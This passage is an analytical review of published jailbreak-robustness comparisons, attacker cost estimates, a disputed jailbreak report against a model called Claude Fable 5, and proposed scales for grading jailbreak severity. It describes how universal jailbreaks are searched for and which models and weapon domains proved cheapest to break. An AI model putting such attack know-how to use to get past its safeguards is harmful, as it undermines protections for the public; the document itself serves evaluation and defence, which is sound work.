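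Timm and colleagues justify this discount by comparing near-duplicates to one slightly larger needle in a haystack, which is harder to find than many scattered ones. The comparison is not entirely convincing, because an attacker who draws at random from a fixed pool needs the same number of draws on average to find the first of ten working attacks, whether or not the ten are similar. The discount makes more sense as a measure of how exposed a model is, since a developer could probably block ten similar attacks with one fix.

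The table compares the estimates for this attacker with those for a "blind" attacker, who skips the screen and runs all 103 trials on every candidate.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, screened | Grok 4.5, blind | Gemini 3.1 Pro, screened | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
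| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

Screening makes the search roughly five to eleven times cheaper. The models rank in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, but the order of the domains depends on the method. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, but its second most expensive, after biology, by the sequential estimate. Perhaps many of Grok's cyber jailbreaks share techniques and so receive a large discount. Both estimates are therefore relevant to deciding which domain needs attention.

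#### The $14,200 lower bound

When FAR.AI finds no universal jailbreak, the number of candidates expected to pass is close to zero and the estimated cost becomes infinite. The cost model then replaces that number with 3, from the rule of three, which gives a lower bound of about $14,200. Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least this much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. Strictly, the bound applies to the average cost, and some attackers would spend less. At a success rate of 0.3%, about a quarter would find a working candidate among their first 100.

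The $14,200 figure should also be treated with caution because it is the same for both kinds of attacker and for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak. The published formula should give different amounts, because models differ in price and an attacker whose candidates all fail the screen would send eight requests per candidate instead of 103. If $14,200 is right for the blind attacker, the formula would give a bound of about $1,100 for the screening attacker. Timm and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Even at the lower amount, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would be the most expensive models to break, but that amount would not support the claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold.

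#### What the dollars leave out

All of these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They exclude the work of collecting 67 techniques, writing requests and building graders, and the cost of replacing banned accounts. An attacker starting from nothing would probably spend more, while an expert who knows which combinations to try could spend less. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore describes the dollar figures as measures of how hard an attack is to find, not as market prices.

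The estimates also depend on what developers charge. If a developer halved its API prices, its model would appear half as expensive to break, with no change to its safeguards. Counting attempts avoids this problem but treats a short prompt and an elaborate computer search as equal effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) instead measures the total computation an attack uses, and finds that the amount needed to break a model varies up to about fivefold between categories of harm. Outsiders can't directly measure the computation inside a closed model, so the practical choice is to publish the number of attempts and the amount of text alongside the dollar cost, which lets readers recalculate the cost when prices change.

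## What the published comparisons found and why they differ

An attacker who finds one model hard to break can switch to another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore argues that safety across the industry depends heavily on the weakest leading models that people can access. Finding those models requires comparing developers, and at least four such comparisons have appeared since May 2026. FAR.AI, Gray Swan and Cisco each published one. The newest is the Safety Index, which Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced in *Toward a safer future* (2026).

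| Comparison | Date | Models and access | Subjects | Attacks | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Leaderboard (FAR.AI) | Tested June–July 2026 | 7 closed models, through developers' APIs | Weapons and cyberattacks | Static combinations of techniques | Attacks that work on at least 54 of 72 requests in a domain |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker (Gray Swan) | Newest results November 2026 | 54 models | Chemical and biological weapons, scored separately | Single messages and conversations | The chance that one attempt succeeds |
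| *Proprietary Problems* (Cisco) | May 2026 | 15 closed models, available through APIs | Many, from murder to profanity | Single prompts, and conversations in which the attacker adapts | The share of prompts, or of attacks within conversations, that succeed |
| Safety Index (Artificial Analysis) | December 2026 | 56 models: closed ones through developers' endpoints, open ones run locally without filters | Harms that almost everyone condemns | Four public evaluations and one set of common attacks | Refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, in one score |

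### All-or-nothing counts and average rates

In FAR.AI's tests of four flagship models, the random and expert pools together produced 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues also found none for the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so the good results for Anthropic and OpenAI don't depend on a single release. But these results are from July and don't cover GPT-6.2 or Gemini 4, which OpenAI and Google had released by November.

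Gray Swan has tested those newer models. Its tracker gives the chance that one attempt gets help with a weapon.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI's models again do better than Google's, but the gap looks much smaller than in FAR.AI's test. Google may have improved its safeguards. The different unit of measurement could also explain much of the change, because FAR.AI counts universal jailbreaks. An attack that works on 65% of requests will rarely pass its final stage, while one that works on 85% almost always will. Two models that differ moderately in how often attacks succeed can therefore differ greatly in how many universal jailbreaks they have.

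An average has the opposite weakness, because it can be low even when one attack always works. FAR.AI's count would include that attack. Gray Swan's measure is useful for estimating how often attempts succeed, and FAR.AI's is useful for finding out whether a reusable attack is easy to find.

Gray Swan gets its attacks from public competitions in which the models are anonymous. Participants can't choose a target by reputation, which removes one of the biases that make competitions hard to use for ranking. They can still concentrate on whichever model they break first. In the November competition, the attack success rate per message ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

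### Single prompts and conversations

Cisco's comparison is the best evidence that the form of an attack can change a ranking. Conley and Chang analysed 2,006 single prompts for each of 15 models, along with 6,986 attacks made during 1,456 conversations. Against Gemini 3 Pro, 18% of the single prompts and 73% of the attacks in conversations succeeded. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.7% and 24.7%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a lower rate in conversations, 7.9% compared with 34% on single prompts. Its single-prompt rate was about the same as that of Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, but in conversations Nova had the lowest rate of the 15 models and Grok had the highest, at 88%.

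Conley and Chang sensibly conclude that models need testing under "iterative pressure", but their figures don't isolate the effect of a conversation. An attacker in a conversation can open with any prompt that works alone, so a conversation shouldn't be harder for the attacker if the requests and the grading are the same. But attack success rates for all three Amazon models were at least 26 points lower in conversations, which suggests that the two tests differed in some other way.

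The difference in topics is a likely cause of the different results. On single prompts, attacks succeeded most often when they sought hate speech, profanity or specialised advice. The conversations used a separate set of categories, including murder and bomb threats. A model that swears on request but won't discuss bombs would look weak in the first test and strong in the second. To measure the effect of conversation, a tester would have to send the same requests both as single prompts and in conversations.

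The figures for conversations are also less precise than they look. Each model faced about 466 attacks, but these came from only about 97 conversations. Conley and Chang calculate their margins of error as if every attack were independent, which gives GPT-5.4 a margin of about four percentage points. If attacks within the same conversation usually succeed or fail together, the margin could be as wide as nine points. In that case, the eight models with the lowest rates, from 7.9% to 16.2%, are too close to rank reliably. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok with reasoning off would still have much higher rates.

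The choice of prompts also affects the results. Cisco's team deliberately included prompts with high success rates, so the results don't measure how often ordinary attacks work. If the team found those prompts by trying them on some of the 15 models, those models would also be at a disadvantage.

Cisco sells AI security products, so it benefits if customers conclude that a model's own safeguards are not enough. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers model developers evaluations that they can cite in their own safety documents, so some of the companies Gray Swan ranks are also potential customers. Findings from either company deserve more weight when they also appear in tests by organisations with other interests, though neither company's interest is a reason to reject its numbers.

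### A score that includes harmless requests

The other three comparisons measure only how often attacks succeed, so a model that refused everything would rank first. Artificial Analysis avoids this by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones about the same type of harm. Its score combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the answer rate on harmless ones, giving the refusal rate more weight.

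The weight given to refusing harmful requests, relative to answering harmless ones, can decide the ranking. If model A refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 92% and answers 97%, then B ranks first when the two rates are weighted equally, and A ranks first when the refusal rate gets 80% of the weight.

| Weight on refusals | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
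| 50% | 89.0 | 94.5 |
| 67% | 92.0 | 93.7 |
| 90% | 96.2 | 92.5 |

With a simple weighted average, A scores higher than B once refusals count for more than about 74% of the score. The right weight depends on the purpose. A hospital choosing a research assistant may care more about getting harmless biology questions answered than a government worried about weapons would. Readers therefore need the two rates as well as the combined score.

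The weighting matters most for cautious systems such as Fable 5. FAR.AI's test found Fable 5 hard to jailbreak, but it did not penalize blocking harmless questions, so the result does not indicate how useful the model is.

#### Closed models with filters, open models without

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own endpoints, where filters may be running. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without any safety classifiers. Both setups are meant to match the conditions a motivated attacker would face, since nobody who downloads a model to misuse it will install a filter.

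This is a reasonable choice for estimating misuse, but it means the index compares closed models as complete systems with open models on their own. A closed model with mediocre refusal training and a good filter could rank above an open model that is better at refusing. Artificial Analysis also distinguishes refusals by an API from refusals by the model, which should help readers tell how much of a closed model's score is due to visible filters.

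The index may underrate open models for a company choosing which model to offer its customers, because the company can add its own filter. But it may overrate how well they resist a skilled attacker, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusal training that the test leaves in place. According to the published summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. It is therefore fairest to use the index to compare open models with each other and closed models with each other.

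The index also starts with a narrow set of harms that have no legitimate use, which reduces the problem of developers having different rules about what their models should refuse. Industry partners, including Microsoft and NVIDIA, helped identify those harms. Some partners develop models, and others, including Cisco and Gray Swan, sell security products or testing. Four of the five evaluations are public, so developers may have tuned their models on them.

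### What survives a change of method

An older comparison helps show which results are stable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores from HELM Safety, a set of tests run at Stanford University. One of them is HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The table puts those November 2025 scores next to the results from Cisco and FAR.AI.

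| Developer | HarmBench score (higher is safer) | Cisco, single prompts | Cisco, conversations | FAR.AI, universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.98 | 3–5% (GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2) | 12–25% | 0 |
| Anthropic | 0.92 | 2–4% | 11–16% | 0 |
| Google | 0.65 | 18% | 73% | 18 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.40 | 24–34% | 43–88% | 63 |
| Amazon | Not included | 34–65% | 8–31% | Not tested |

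In all four columns, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models do better than Google's and SpaceXAI's. GPT-6.2 also does better than Gemini 4 in Gray Swan's figures. The tests spanned a year and used different requests, attacks, graders and units, so the method is unlikely to explain the gap. Over-refusal doesn't seem to explain it either, at least in the 2025 data. The same set of tests included XSTest, which checks whether models refuse harmless questions, and the four developers' models scored between 0.96 and 0.99 on it.

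This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than several independent confirmations would be, because testers borrow attacks from the same public sources. The findings also apply to these companies' recent models and could change with the next release.

The order within each pair is much less certain. OpenAI leads Anthropic on HarmBench, the Claude models do better than GPT-5.4 in Cisco's conversations, and FAR.AI's test can't distinguish between the two companies. Grok usually does worse than Gemini, but in Cisco's conversations Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on did better, giving way 43% of the time against 73% for Gemini 3 Pro. On single prompts it did worse, at 24% against 18%. Amazon's position depends on which of Cisco's two tests is used.

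Another finding that holds up is that persistent users can get something harmful out of every model. In Cisco's conversations, 7.9% of attacks succeeded even against Nova 2 Lite. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers had got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns. The headline also gives success rates of up to 88%. That figure matches Conley and Chang's rate for Grok across all subjects, so it may not refer to biological weapons alone.

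The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, got a similar result from four covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026). All four chatbots refused at first and then gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests are far too few to rank the chatbots.

Like Franco's results, these reports concern single dangerous answers, so they don't contradict FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

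### Why the remaining results differ

FAR.AI and Cisco tested no model versions in common, so it is hard to identify the cause of any particular disagreement between them. For example, a difference in their Gemini results could be due to the method or to the change from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro. Comparisons within one test, or between two tests of the same version, are much more informative.

#### Attacks

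Two tests used the same version of Grok, 4.5, and got different results. A researcher who tried one undisclosed jailbreak on 179 requests got only one harmful reply, which was incomplete, whereas FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations. The results are compatible because more than 90% of FAR.AI's combinations didn't produce a universal jailbreak for Grok, so a test with one attack can easily pick one that fails.

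#### Subjects

FAR.AI's results also varied greatly by domain when everything else stayed the same. It found no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it found them for both models in every other domain. Gemini's API blocked nearly all direct requests about biology and almost none about anything else, so Google had apparently filtered biology and relied on the model itself to refuse requests in the other domains.

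In Gray Swan's test, by contrast, all three models were slightly weaker on biological weapons than on chemical ones. For Gemini 4 Neon, the difference is half a percentage point and may be due to chance. Gray Swan's biology requests may also be easier for attacks to exploit. FAR.AI's graders missed a third of the successful biology attacks, which would make biology look safer than it was. Together, the two tests don't support a general claim that biology is the best-defended subject.

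#### Filters

Filters that stop direct requests can't explain all of the gap between developers. OpenAI's API let at least 97% of direct chemistry requests through to GPT-5.6 Sol, about the same share as Google's API did for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet Gemini had several universal jailbreaks in chemistry, while GPT-5.6 Sol had none. OpenAI's advantage in chemistry must come from something else, such as better refusal training, filters that respond to jailbreak attempts, or monitors that stop an answer partway through.

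#### Dates

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' refusal scores change from day to day, and treats this as evidence that developers are modifying their safeguards. Scores would vary somewhat anyway because replies are partly random, so a tester should compare the daily changes with the spread between repeated runs on one day. Differences in testing dates could explain small disagreements between the comparisons, but they are a poor explanation for the gap between the two pairs of developers, which has lasted through several generations of models.

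#### Graders

Grading errors matter most where success rates are lowest. Cisco's single prompts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.2% of cases, about the rate at which FAR.AI's graders mistake failures for successes. Conley and Chang used outcome labels from an earlier process and did not recheck them, so some or all of that 2.2% could be error.

Ratios between such small numbers are therefore unreliable. Conley and Chang describe GPT-5.4's rise from 2.7% to 24.7% as a ninefold increase. If two percentage points of each figure were grading errors, the increase would be more than thirtyfold. The difference would be 22 points in both cases, so it is the better figure to quote.

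### Capability or investment

These comparisons also bear on whether models will become harder to jailbreak simply by becoming more capable. A more capable model might be better at recognising the purpose of a request, but it would also be better at reading disguised text and following an attacker's complicated instructions.

The main direct evidence is the weak relationship between capability and robustness in the competition that UK AISI ran with Gray Swan. Davies measured capability by scores on GPQA, a science test, and found an R² of 0.097, which means that a straight-line relationship with capability accounts for about 10% of the variation in robustness (a correlation of about 0.31). Davies attributes the large improvements in robustness to targeted investment rather than capability, such as separate classifiers and additional training against attacks.

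The low R² doesn't establish this on its own. The other 90% of the variation comes partly from chance and from differences in policy and in how hard people attacked each model. GPQA is also a flawed measure of capability, as Davies acknowledges, and errors in a measure usually weaken its correlation with anything else.

Comparisons that hold capability fixed give better evidence that developers' investment makes models harder to jailbreak. UK AISI took far longer to jailbreak the same model on biological misuse than on other subjects, and Davies says the difference came from developers' work on a narrow set of requests. FAR.AI's results for Gemini show a similar gap between biology and the other domains.

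Results from 2026 also count against the idea that more capable models resist attacks better. In Cisco's conversations, attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4 about twice as often as against its smaller versions, Mini and Nano. Random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for the older Grok 4.3. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reported success rates of 98–100% in every domain it tested against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model. One public jailbreak developed for the model's predecessor still worked unchanged. Blocking a known prompt requires little more than a decision to do it, so that failure is stronger evidence about the developer's effort than about the model's intelligence.

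Conley and Chang, however, cite a 2024 analysis by Ren and colleagues, which found that scores on static attack tests closely track general capability, while resistance to adaptive attacks does not. If that still holds, capable models could score well on a static suite such as FAR.AI's without any added safety work. But capability can't be the main explanation for FAR.AI's results, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was Google's flagship model and still did badly.

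Timm and colleagues, like Davies, attribute robustness to investment. They note that Anthropic deployed layered defences with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT Agent that July, so both companies had at least a year to improve them before FAR.AI's test. This timing fits the results, but it covers only two companies, and without comparable spending figures nobody can calculate how much a given investment improves robustness. The two explanations overlap, since a developer with a more capable model can use it to monitor conversations and search for new attacks, but the developer still has to decide to build those defences and extend them beyond biology.

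## Verifying and grading a reported failure

A single reported jailbreak can have larger consequences than any ranking. Claude Fable 5 was offline for nearly three weeks because of the Amazon researchers' report, while the people involved still disagreed about what the researchers had found. Six checks, run in order, would settle most disagreements of this kind. The table applies them to an invented report of a jailbreak that gets a model to find and exploit software flaws.

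| Check | Invented result | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the attack on the same version and access path | 14 of 20 tries succeed | A lucky reply, an altered transcript or an answer from a different model |
| Make the same request without the attack | 0 of 20 tries succeed | A model that would have answered anyway |
| Apply the attack to held-out requests in the same domain | 18 of 40 requests seem to succeed | An attack that works only on the reporter's own example |
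| Have people grade those replies blind | 15 of the 18 give harmful help | A verdict that depends on who reported the attack |
| Have an expert judge their accuracy | 10 of the 15 are correct | Convincing nonsense |
| Look for the same help elsewhere | Other available tools match 8 of the 10 | Help that an attacker could already get |

The reporter could truthfully say that this attack works 70% of the time, and the developer could truthfully say that it gives attackers something new on only 5% of requests (two of 40).

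A reported failure may be real even if a rerun doesn't reproduce it. The developer may have fixed the problem, or the attack may work only occasionally. An attack that succeeds on 10% of tries has a 12% chance of failing 20 times in a row. The person checking therefore needs the exact prompt, date, settings and full response. They should also start a new conversation on an account with no saved instructions.

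If the model answers the plain request, there was no jailbreak, but the developer may still have a gap to fix.

Someone other than the reporter should choose the held-out requests. Rejecting a claim of universality takes far less work than confirming one, which requires a full set of requests. If an attack really works on 75% of requests, it will fail on four randomly chosen requests in a row only about once in 256 times.

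Blind grading matters because both sides have a stake in the result. The researcher may want a bounty, and the developer may want to avoid dealing with a confirmed failure. Graders should see the replies mixed with others from the same model, with no indication of which came from the attack. A validated automated grader can do the first pass.

The expert should also count wrong answers. If a model lists 50 supposed vulnerabilities and only three are real, an attacker still needs the skill to pick out those three.

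The last check is the easiest to get wrong. Finding a flaw in a large program is much harder than recognising it when shown the right few lines, so a weaker model given only those lines will look as capable as a stronger one that searched the whole program. The alternative tool also has to be available in practice. If the weaker model needs its own jailbreak before it will help, the attacker doesn't yet have an easy substitute.

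### The Claude Fable 5 case

By June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government had learned of the Amazon report. According to Anthropic, the researchers had gotten the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the US think tank CNAS, reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic's account mentions only Amazon.

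It is also unclear how the report reached Washington. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly also discussed the matter with US officials. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* does not establish whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the government's request. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, invoking national security powers. The order barred all foreign nationals from the model, including those living in the United States. CNAS describes it as the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model.

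One dispute is whether Anthropic had a chance to act first. CNAS writes that the order came when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. But IBTimes UK cites a person familiar with the company who said Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic had treated Amazon's findings as an ordinary bug report and the government's first message was the order.

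The other dispute is about severity. The administration relied on what it called a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic described a potential narrow jailbreak supported only by "verbal evidence". Yet by June 13 Anthropic had shown Amazon's written report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security company Luta Security, so "verbal evidence" may refer to what the government had given Anthropic. Moussouris told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents of the report (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Hers is the most useful outside opinion from the first days of the dispute, though she is only one expert and Anthropic chose to consult her.

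Anthropic's description also changed. On June 13, Axios quoted an Anthropic source saying the technique did not demonstrate a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. By June 30, the company was calling it a bypass of the safeguards and had trained a new classifier to stop it. Anthropic still considered the bypass minor because it had reached only the safety margin, meaning requests that the classifiers block purely out of caution.

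That explanation fits the vulnerability finding better than it fits the exploit code. Anthropic put exploit development in the high-risk group in its July list of cybersecurity uses, and the company says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Defenders do write exploit code to prove that a flaw is real, and Anthropic describes everything in the report as routine defensive work. But by the company's own list, at least the exploit code looks like a failure of the safeguards.

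The last of the six checks, which Anthropic ran itself, assesses whether the failure helped attackers. In its tests, many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little or nothing new, although Anthropic doesn't say how much guidance the other models received.

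Tests on vulnerabilities that Haiku-class models can handle are weaker evidence about the prompting technique, because they don't show whether it could also unlock more advanced abilities. The government had reason to ask about this, since Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Harder held-out tasks would answer the question. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capability, but its post gives no results for such tasks.

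The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were extraordinarily strong. That judgement covers the safeguards as a whole, so it does not replace a separate check of what Amazon's technique could do. On June 26, the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models.

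The Amazon report may not have been the most serious finding about Fable 5. CNAS notes that, according to the model card (Anthropic's technical description of the model), UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic work within days. Anthropic said on June 30 that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, so it presumably considered UK AISI's jailbreak narrower. The industry had no common scale for comparing that jailbreak with Amazon's finding.

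### Anthropic's severity scale

In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors use it to score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | Output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if misused |
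| Breadth: how many different targets or tasks it works on | A single vulnerability, which scores zero | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt that works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it confidential | Already public |

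The first and third axes concern different kinds of skill. Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows about hacking, while ease of weaponisation depends on how good the attacker has to be at prompting language models.

The four scores add up to a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two of the company's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack taken from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

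If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique is. Otherwise, the summed scores give a provisional level, which assessors may use their judgement to raise but never to lower. They might raise it, for example, if the weakness will take a long time to fix or if the jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with other known problems.

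The second rule is useful because adding the scores can put jailbreaks in the wrong order. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. A prompt that gives slight help with many tasks, works for novices, and is famous might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A technique that gives experts dangerous help with just as many tasks, takes some skill to use, and is confidential might score 4 + 4 + 2 + 0 = 10. An assessor who thinks the second is worse can raise its level, but can't lower the level of the first.

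#### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j that let attackers take control of servers. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds this flaw, and scores the jailbreak at different dates.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could find Log4Shell in December 2021, so capability gain is high and the assessor goes on to the other axes. If the technique finds only this one vulnerability, breadth is zero, which lowers the total. The assessor could then raise the level, because the draft lists a new and critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

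Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that gets a model to find it provides no capability gain. Scoring stops there and the jailbreak gets a CJS-0 rating, even though the model's output is the same as before. The change in rating makes sense if the scale is meant to measure what attackers gain, since they can find such a well-known flaw without a jailbreak.

But the example also shows how the stopping rule could go wrong. A responsible researcher may choose an old, harmless flaw to demonstrate a technique that would work equally well on unknown ones. If the assessor scores only the demonstration, the finding scores zero and nobody checks how widely the technique works. The assessor should first try the technique on held-out tasks, then base the capability gain score on the most dangerous help the technique produces. Testing on held-out tasks would also have answered the main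 open question about Amazon's technique.

#### A baseline that other companies can move

Capability gain can also fall when another company releases a model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) studied an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that can build complete exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They published the work through Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but ratings for jailbreaks of Anthropic's own models depend on findings like these.

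A jailbreak that got Fable 5 to build a moderately difficult exploit might have scored well above zero in June. After GLM-5.3 came out, an attacker could get similar help from that model, so the same jailbreak would probably score lower, even though Fable 5's safeguards had failed just as badly. A government deciding whether to take a model offline should consider the lower score, because removing the model would do less to stop attackers. But a tester judging the safeguards should not treat the failure as less serious because another model offers similar help.

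### The Frontier Model Forum's system and the comparison with CVSS

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). These criteria closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The clearest change is that the proposal comes from an industry-supported non-profit, whose six member companies are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic did not name OpenAI or Meta among its partners when it announced its own scale.

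Ferreira compares the Forum's system to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* also describes Anthropic's draft as explicitly modelled on CVSS. CVSS rates a flaw from 0 to 10 using fixed questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how much damage would follow. Its main attraction is that security teams at different companies can use the same number to decide what to fix first.

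Log4Shell's CVSS base score is 10, the maximum. It stayed at 10 after scanners could detect the flaw, because the score describes the flaw itself and an unpatched server is as exposed as ever. But a jailbreak that finds Log4Shell today rates zero on Anthropic's CJS scale, which describes how much an attacker gains at a particular time. A CJS level is therefore hard to interpret without the date and a list of the tools the assessor used for comparison.

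CVSS's optional adjustments for changing circumstances can lower a score, for instance when no working exploit is known. Anthropic's rule allows only increases after the provisional score. This is a sensible precaution when the assessor has an interest in a low score, but it means assessors must correct an overstated risk earlier, in the scores for the separate axes.

Jailbreaks are also harder for outsiders to check than software flaws. Anyone can install an old version of a program and reproduce a flaw years later. When a developer updates the classifiers on a hosted model, ordinary users lose access to the old ones. CAISI was able to test Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the June change, but a researcher who read about the case in July could test only the new ones. In addition, a jailbreak may work on only one try in ten, while a software exploit tends to work reliably once the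 conditions are right.

### Who should do the grading

The obvious objection to these scales is that developers will grade their own models. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic made the model, compared the reported outputs with those of other models, and then published the draft scale. A severe rating could have kept Anthropic's main product off the market.

Software companies, too, often publish severity scores (CVSS) for flaws in their own products. But outsiders can usually work out a score from a public description, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database has published its own scores for many flaws. Outsiders can't score a jailbreak whose prompt and outputs are secret.

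The rule against lowering a score stops a developer from marking a finding down at the end, but the developer can still score it low on each axis, and a single zero for capability gain ends the assessment. Whether that score is zero depends on which alternative tools the developer tests and how much help it gives those tools. Capability gain is therefore the score that most needs an independent assessor.

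The Forum's involvement helps somewhat, since competitors have less reason to excuse a developer's failures than the developer does. But all six members sell or release models, and they share an interest in keeping governments from treating jailbreaks as grounds for suspension. Amazon both reported the Fable 5 bypass and later joined Anthropic in drafting the scale. Fortune (2026) reported that the partners also planned a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks, which would make the ratings matter more.

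CNAS proposes that two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, run a permanent process to collect reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on models from across the industry and assess the severity. Testing variants would show whether a developer has fixed the weakness or only blocked one wording, and testing other models would provide much of the evidence needed to assess capability gain.

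CNAS also proposes its own four axes: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Unlocks combines how dangerous the content is with whether people could already get it, and diffusion covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. Depth, which has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft, covers whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. That measure would have helped describe UK AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5, which became more serious when the institute extended it to agentic work.

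A government assessor might not be neutral. The Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk not long before the June order, as ITPro points out, and senior officials had clashed publicly with the company. CAISI's technical staff might well have judged the Amazon report on its merits, but Anthropic would have had some reason to doubt that they would.

Every available grader has an interest in the result, so the best protection is to make the grading easy to challenge. The developer and one outside assessor could score each axis separately, before seeing each other's scores. They could then publish both sets of scores, their reasons, and the list of comparison tools without revealing the prompt. If they disagreed only about capability gain, readers would know which test to repeat.

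### A jailbreak that outsiders cannot test

In July 2026 the researcher known as Pliny the Liberator announced a universal jailbreak but withheld the prompt. Without it, outsiders can't run even the first of the six checks. They also can't give the jailbreak a CJS level, because they can't measure its capability gain or breadth. Recording the claim as CJS-0 would be a mistake, because that level means an assessor found no gain.

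There are good reasons to keep a working universal jailbreak from the public, so withholding the prompt doesn't suggest that the claim is false. UK AISI doesn't publish its prompts for OpenAI's models either. But OpenAI reproduced the institute's attacks on GPT-5.6, so a second party with an interest in finding them ineffective confirmed that they worked. An announcement alone lacks that confirmation, however good the researcher's record.

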